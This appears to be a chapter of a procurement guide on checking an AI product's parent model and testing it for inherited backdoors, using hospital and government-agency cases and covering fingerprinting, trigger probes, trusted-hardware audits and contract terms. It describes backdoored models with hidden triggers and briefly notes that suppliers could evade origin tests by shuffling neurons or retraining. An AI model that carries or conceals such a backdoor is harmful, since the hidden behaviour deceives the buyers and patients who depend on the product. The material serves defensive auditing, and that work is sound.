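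A newer method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), searches the weights for the trigger without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, both models in those tests were tiny by current standards, and the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall in eight models trained with a penalty against it.

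Investigators can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments that used simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The probes ranked harmful cases above harmless ones more than 99% of the time, in some tests without any examples of the trigger. Cumulus would have to run such a probe for the hospital, because only the host can see the model's internal activity. Detecting a trigger is easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals that almost perfectly identified prompts with a trigger, but some of those signals did not control the model's response to it.

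### What the hospital can do with a parent's name

If researchers publish the trigger for a backdoor in Tern-8B, the hospital can test LetterMate without seeing its weights. It could have LetterMate summarize 100 invented patient letters with and without the trigger, then compare the summaries. If the trigger has no effect on any of them, it probably works less than 3% of the time in such letters (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hospital should look for any unexpected change, because Huang and colleagues found that retraining can attach an old trigger to a new behavior. It should also try the trigger in different positions and with slightly different wording.

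A hospital that didn't know LetterMate came from Tern-8B would have no reason to run this test. The hospital also needs to know the exact version, since Northfield may have downloaded Tern-8B before it was trained on the poisoned data. Even if Northfield used an affected version, its own training may have removed the backdoor, so the connection doesn't prove that LetterMate is compromised.

Knowing the parent model's name also helps before anyone reports a flaw. If Northfield won't share its own weights, the hospital can hire a laboratory to download Tern-8B and scan it. The scan would not cover a backdoor introduced later by Northfield's adapter or one in the separate vision encoder.

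LetterMate could have a backdoor even if the scan finds nothing and nobody has issued a warning about any of its ancestors. The hospital should therefore test LetterMate on the kinds of letters the hospital handles, and limit what the product can do without a person checking its work.

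## Combining the evidence, writing the contract and deciding

A government agency wants an assistant that answers questions about permit applications, including scanned ones. Marlow, a reseller, offers FileHand, which is made by Fenwick and advertised as "domestically developed". (All names and prices in this example are fictional.) The law lets the agency use a foreign base model, but the agency's own policy is to test such models for hidden flaws and limit what they can do. It therefore has to find out whether Fenwick trained FileHand from scratch, because "domestically developed" could also describe a product built on a foreign model.

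### The order of the checks

The agency should start with the cheapest checks, since a bad result may save it from paying for the others.

| Check | Cost | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the developer | $200 | A specific answer: continue | No answer: refuse |
| Component list and published figures | $1,000 | Consistent list, feasible training: continue | A contradiction the developer can't explain: refuse |
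| Test questions sent to the product | $2,000 | No match: accept if the use is low-risk, otherwise compare weights | A match: compare weights |
| Weight comparison | $20,000 | No match in any component: accept | A match the developer denied in writing: refuse |
| Training records | $50,000 | Complete from the first checkpoint: accept | An unexplained gap at the start: refuse |

If the developer names a parent model at any stage, the agency should verify that parent and decide whether to accept it with conditions. The agency needs the training records only if it requires proof that the model was trained from scratch, because comparing weights can't detect an unpublished parent. Most of the cost of comparing weights comes from getting access to them. The agency can download the weights of an open-weight product, so it should compare them before sending any test questions.

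Marlow doesn't know which model FileHand uses, so the agency asks Fenwick. Fenwick replies that it uses "our proprietary model, Fenwick-32B", which could also describe a fine-tune of someone else's model. When the agency asks again, Fenwick states in writing that it trained the model from scratch. The component list is consistent and the claimed training is feasible. But when the agency has FileHand continue unfinished sentences, the answers match Lanner-32B, a foreign open-weight model, more closely than any of the control models.

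### What a positive result means

The chance that FileHand really descends from Lanner-32B depends on the test's error rates and on how common undisclosed derivation is. Suppose 10% of products sold as trained from scratch have an undisclosed parent. Suppose also that the whole search, covering every candidate parent, detects 85% of these products and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 1,000 products:

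- 100 have an undisclosed parent, and the test flags 85 of them.
- 900 don't, and the test flags 18 of them.

The chance that a product has an undisclosed parent is therefore

after a positive result: 85 / (85 + 18) ≈ 83%

after a negative result: 15 / (15 + 882) ≈ 1.7%

An agency that refused every flagged product would be wrong about more than one in six of them. A positive result is a good reason to pay for a weight comparison but a poor basis for an accusation. A negative result may be enough for a low-risk purchase.

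The 10% is a guess, and the answer changes considerably with other starting estimates:

| Estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 83% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 95% | 6.2% |

The agency should write down its estimate before it sees the result, or it may be tempted to choose an estimate that justifies the decision it already prefers.

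### Why a second fingerprint may add little

If the agency runs a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the second test will flag on average about 72 of the 85 derived products and 0.36 of the 18 others. A second positive result therefore raises the probability that a product is derived from 83% to 99.5%.

But two fingerprints that measure the same features tend to make the same mistakes. If the second test flags 95% of the 85 derived products and half of the 18 others, the probability rises only to

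80.75 / (80.75 + 9) ≈ 90%

SELF and GhostSpec both compare singular values, so similar training recipes could cause errors in both. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) groups white-box fingerprints by whether they use the stored weights, the model's activity as it processes text, or the gradients (the signals used to adjust weights during training). Choosing tests from different groups helps but doesn't guarantee independence, because similar training text can make both the activity and the answers of unrelated models look alike.

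The agency should choose a second test that wouldn't show a match if the most likely innocent explanation were true. When it shows Fenwick the matching answers, Fenwick says it trained its model on text written by Lanner-32B. That training could make the answers match but not the weights, so the agency needs to compare the weights.

### When suppliers expect the test

Researchers usually measure detection rates on models whose developers weren't trying to hide anything. *iSeal* (2025) argues that earlier methods of proving ownership are unreliable against someone who fully controls the suspect model. If agencies routinely tested for origin, dishonest suppliers could prepare by shuffling neurons or training the model to answer differently.

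If this cut the detection rate from 85% to 30%, the chance of an undisclosed parent after a negative result would rise from 1.7% to 7.4%. The chance after a positive result would fall from 83% to 63%, because the test would catch fewer undisclosed parents but still flag the same 18 honest products.

Announcing the tests should also persuade some suppliers to disclose a parent model they would otherwise have left out. Undisclosed derivation would then be rarer, but the suppliers still hiding a parent would be the ones most willing to put effort into concealing it. The agency should therefore announce that it tests for origin but keep the exact questions and the list of candidate parents secret.

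### Checking weights that the supplier won't hand over

Fenwick refuses to send the agency its weights, which are its main asset. An honest company could reasonably refuse, because anyone with a copy could use or leak them.

**An independent laboratory** could receive the weights under a confidentiality agreement and report only the result. It could choose its own tests, run controls and examine each component. Examining each component matters for FileHand because it reads scans, and *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that white-box fingerprints designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images. But Fenwick would have to trust the laboratory with a copy of the weights. Inspectors could work at Fenwick's offices instead, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that giving inspectors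 access alongside developers also brings privacy and security risks. The nearest public precedent is South Korea's review of its national models, in which outside specialists read the training logs.

**Fenwick could compute the fingerprints itself** and send the agency only the scores. It can download Lanner-32B, so the weights of Fenwick-32B never have to leave the building. This is the cheapest option and is already possible with Cisco's free tool, but Fenwick could run the tool on a model other than Fenwick-32B. A laboratory employee should therefore watch the test and record the hash of the model files.

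*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that many proposals for private audits let the model's owner see and approve the test. This is a serious problem when the test consists of secret safety questions. It matters less for checking origin, since many good weight comparisons are already public, but advance notice would give Fenwick time to alter the model, so the agency should include a test that still works after someone shuffles the neurons.

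**Trusted hardware** could compare the weights without showing them to either the agency or a laboratory:

1. The agency and Fenwick agree on a comparison program and record its hash.
2. Fenwick encrypts its weights so that only the protected area of the chip can open them.
3. The program loads Lanner-32B and some control models, compares them with Fenwick's weights, and outputs only the scores and the weights' hash.
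4. The chip signs a report showing which program ran and what it produced.
5. The hosting company proves, also with trusted hardware, that FileHand runs on weights with the same hash.

Without the last step, Fenwick could submit an innocent model and serve another.

Developers and auditors have used trusted hardware to test how a model behaves. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which evaluators ran secret questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected NVIDIA H100 chip. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an earlier trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI security institute, that used public stand-ins such as GPT-2 and took under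 two hours.

These trials did not test origin, but other work comes closer to doing so. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a protocol in which a chip certifies that a quantized model with one hash came from a model with a different hash, without revealing either model's weights. Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing, reports that the group Pour Demain let auditors record a model's internal activity in this way, at an overhead of 33–38%. Fingerprints based on activations require access to that internal activity.

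*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run large models entirely inside trusted hardware, because memory is limited and speeds are slow. The Gemini pilot weakens that objection for running a model, though not for training one. Comparing stored weights should be easier than running the model, because the program can load one layer at a time. Step 5 also has a commercial precedent in a Microsoft Azure service, described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), that lets outsiders verify which versions of a model and its system prompt are approved. But the field is still developing, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* asks researchers and companies for ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights.

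A zero-knowledge proof, which uses mathematics to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in principle replace the chip. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs for AI models. It also found that producing them for the largest models would take far too much computing to be commercially viable.

For a single purchase, a supervised test at Fenwick's offices is probably the best choice. Trusted hardware makes more sense for a developer that has to satisfy many buyers. A laboratory employee watches the test, and Fenwick's language model matches Lanner-32B with a p-value below one in a billion. The employee also confirms that the hosting company runs the same files. The agency refuses FileHand because Fenwick made a false written statement about its origin.

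### Accepting a disclosed foreign base

The second-best bid came from a company called Holt, which disclosed that it had fine-tuned Lanner-32B. The agency can reasonably buy Holt's product even though it refused another product built on the same model. If it rejected every product with a disclosed foreign base model, Holt would lose the contract for being honest, and other suppliers would have more reason to copy Fenwick.

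Building on an open-weight model also saves money. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports the Business Software Alliance's view that companies across industries benefit from lower AI costs. ACT, a trade group for small developers, adds that its members can adapt such models to specialized fields but can't afford to train their own. Both groups represent companies that gain from open models, but the cost advantage is real. It doesn't depend on the model being foreign, so the agency should also ask whether a domestic base model would work as well.

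The strongest reason for caution is that tests can miss a backdoor. The agency could reduce the harm by requiring Holt to:

- keep a copy of the exact version it fine-tuned, so that the foreign developer can't withdraw or change it
- run the product on domestic servers and block connections the product doesn't need
- let the agency test the product on realistic applications, including scans
- leave every decision about a permit to a member of staff
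- show that it could move the product to another base model

These conditions cost money, so a domestic base model might be cheaper overall. They also can't override a legal ban. The Department of War (2026), for example, told US defense contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for most purposes. A defense agency considering a product built on Alibaba's Qwen would need legal advice before paying for tests.

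### What to put in the contract

Published contract terms, especially the GSA clause for federal AI purchases, are useful templates. But they mostly concern government data, so a buyer has to add terms about which earlier models a model was derived from.

**A named parent.** The contract should identify both the product's weights and the parent's exact version:

> The language model (SHA-256: 5e1b…) descends from Lanner-32B, commit 7be2 (SHA-256: c93a…), and from no other trained weights. Schedule A lists the parents of every other component.

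This gives a laboratory a specific claim to check, but a supplier that uses another company's interface may have no file to hash. It should then name the model and version and get the hash from the host if it can. GSA's June draft would have let contractors disclose their models up to 120 days after starting work if the contract set no other date, which is too late to help a buyer choose a product.

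**A warranty of origin.** A warranty makes a false statement a breach of contract even if the buyer can't prove that the supplier intended to deceive. Holt knows which model it downloaded, so it should guarantee that fact without qualification. Suppliers can reasonably object to guaranteeing what they can't see, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, says that companies that integrate a model usually can't see how its developer trained it. For Lanner-32B's own history, it is therefore fairer to require Holt to make reasonable inquiries and report the answers honestly.

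**Notice before changes.** Without this term, Holt could replace the model after the agency had tested it. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model. According to PilieroMazza, a law firm, the draft also gave agencies side-by-side access to the old and new models for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one.

ACT objected that the draft counted any modification that "could affect" security or reliability as a material change, which might include hundreds of routine software updates a day. A buyer tracking origin can avoid this problem by requiring notice only when the parent model, the host or the hash of the weights changes. Urgent security fixes need an exception that allows notice afterwards.

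**Duties passed on to subcontractors.** Holt's promises mean little if its hosting company can change the weights without telling Holt. But large AI providers often use standard terms that small customers can't negotiate, and the Coalition says these providers don't write separate attestations for each contract. The Coalition proposes accepting published documents such as SOC 2 reports instead. Those cover a company's security controls and don't normally name a model's parent. The buyer could accept them for security and require a short statement about origin from whoever controls the weights. The publisher of a free model has no contract with Holt, so Holt should check that model's history itself.

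**A right to test.** Testing lets the buyer check whether the warranty is true, and the final GSA clause lets the government run its own automated assessments. Suppliers worry about secret or arbitrary standards. ACT wanted agencies to describe their benchmarks when they sign a contract, but acknowledged that a company could train its model to pass a test it knows in detail. As a compromise, the buyer could disclose the type of test and its known error rates in advance, keep the questions secret, and show the supplier the evidence before acting on a bad result.

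**Remedies.** The buyer needs to be able to suspend the product, leave the contract and recover its costs. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, as Will reported. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $200,000 order the cap is $50,000, so an agency that spent $80,000 removing the model would have to cover the other $30,000. The cap does make the risk easier for suppliers to insure or price.

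The final clause also requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers asked for time to correct problems before losing a contract, which is fair for a missing hash or an incomplete list. But if the supplier lied about the parent model, correcting the paperwork won't restore trust, so the buyer should be able to leave immediately. A reseller with little money may be unable to pay damages, so the buyer should hold back part of the price until it has finished its tests.

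### Cost and small suppliers

Comparing the weights of all 1,000 hypothetical products would cost $20 million. Sending test questions to every product and comparing weights only for the 103 flagged ones would cost about $4.1 million. This saves almost 80% but misses 15 of the 100 products with undisclosed parents, so buyers with more at stake may prefer to compare weights every time.

A $20,000 comparison is 10% of a $200,000 contract but only 0.1% of a $20 million one. If every supplier had to pay for its own comparison, the rule would favor large companies whether or not they were honest. The agency should pay for the comparison and recover the cost from the supplier if the supplier's statement turns out to be false.

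One laboratory report could also serve many buyers, as long as it gives the hash of the weights and lists the parent models the laboratory checked. The Coalition suggested something similar for contract terms, asking GSA to negotiate once with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it accepts. The list would save small contractors a lot of work, but it could steer them toward the largest model developers.

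An agency that needs training records should say so before bidding starts, and should not treat a small company's missing records as evidence of copying.

### After the purchase

When the agency accepts Holt's product, it should save the hash and the product's answers to a fixed set of questions. It can then repeat the questions at irregular intervals to see whether the model has changed. False alarms add up over time. With a 2% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 monthly tests is

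1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

The agency should therefore repeat a failed test before suspending the product. If Holt announces a new version with the same parent, the agency needs to retest accuracy and security and quickly check that the weights still match. If the parent has changed, the agency needs to start again with the written questions.

The agency also needs a register of all its AI products that lists each component's version, parent, host and users, and records whether the agency verified the parent or accepted the supplier's word. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, all federal agencies were ordered in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. To carry out such an order, an agency has to find both its direct subscriptions and any other software that uses the company's models.

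A security flaw requires a similar search. Suppose the agency has 40 AI products, and researchers find a backdoor in commit 7be2 of Lanner-32B and publish its trigger. Three of the products list that commit as an ancestor, two list Lanner-32B without a version, and six list an unknown parent. The agency should immediately restrict the three known descendants, ask the suppliers of the other eight for details, and try the trigger on all eleven. It should also test any of the remaining 29 whose origin it never verified, starting with those that handle the most sensitive work.
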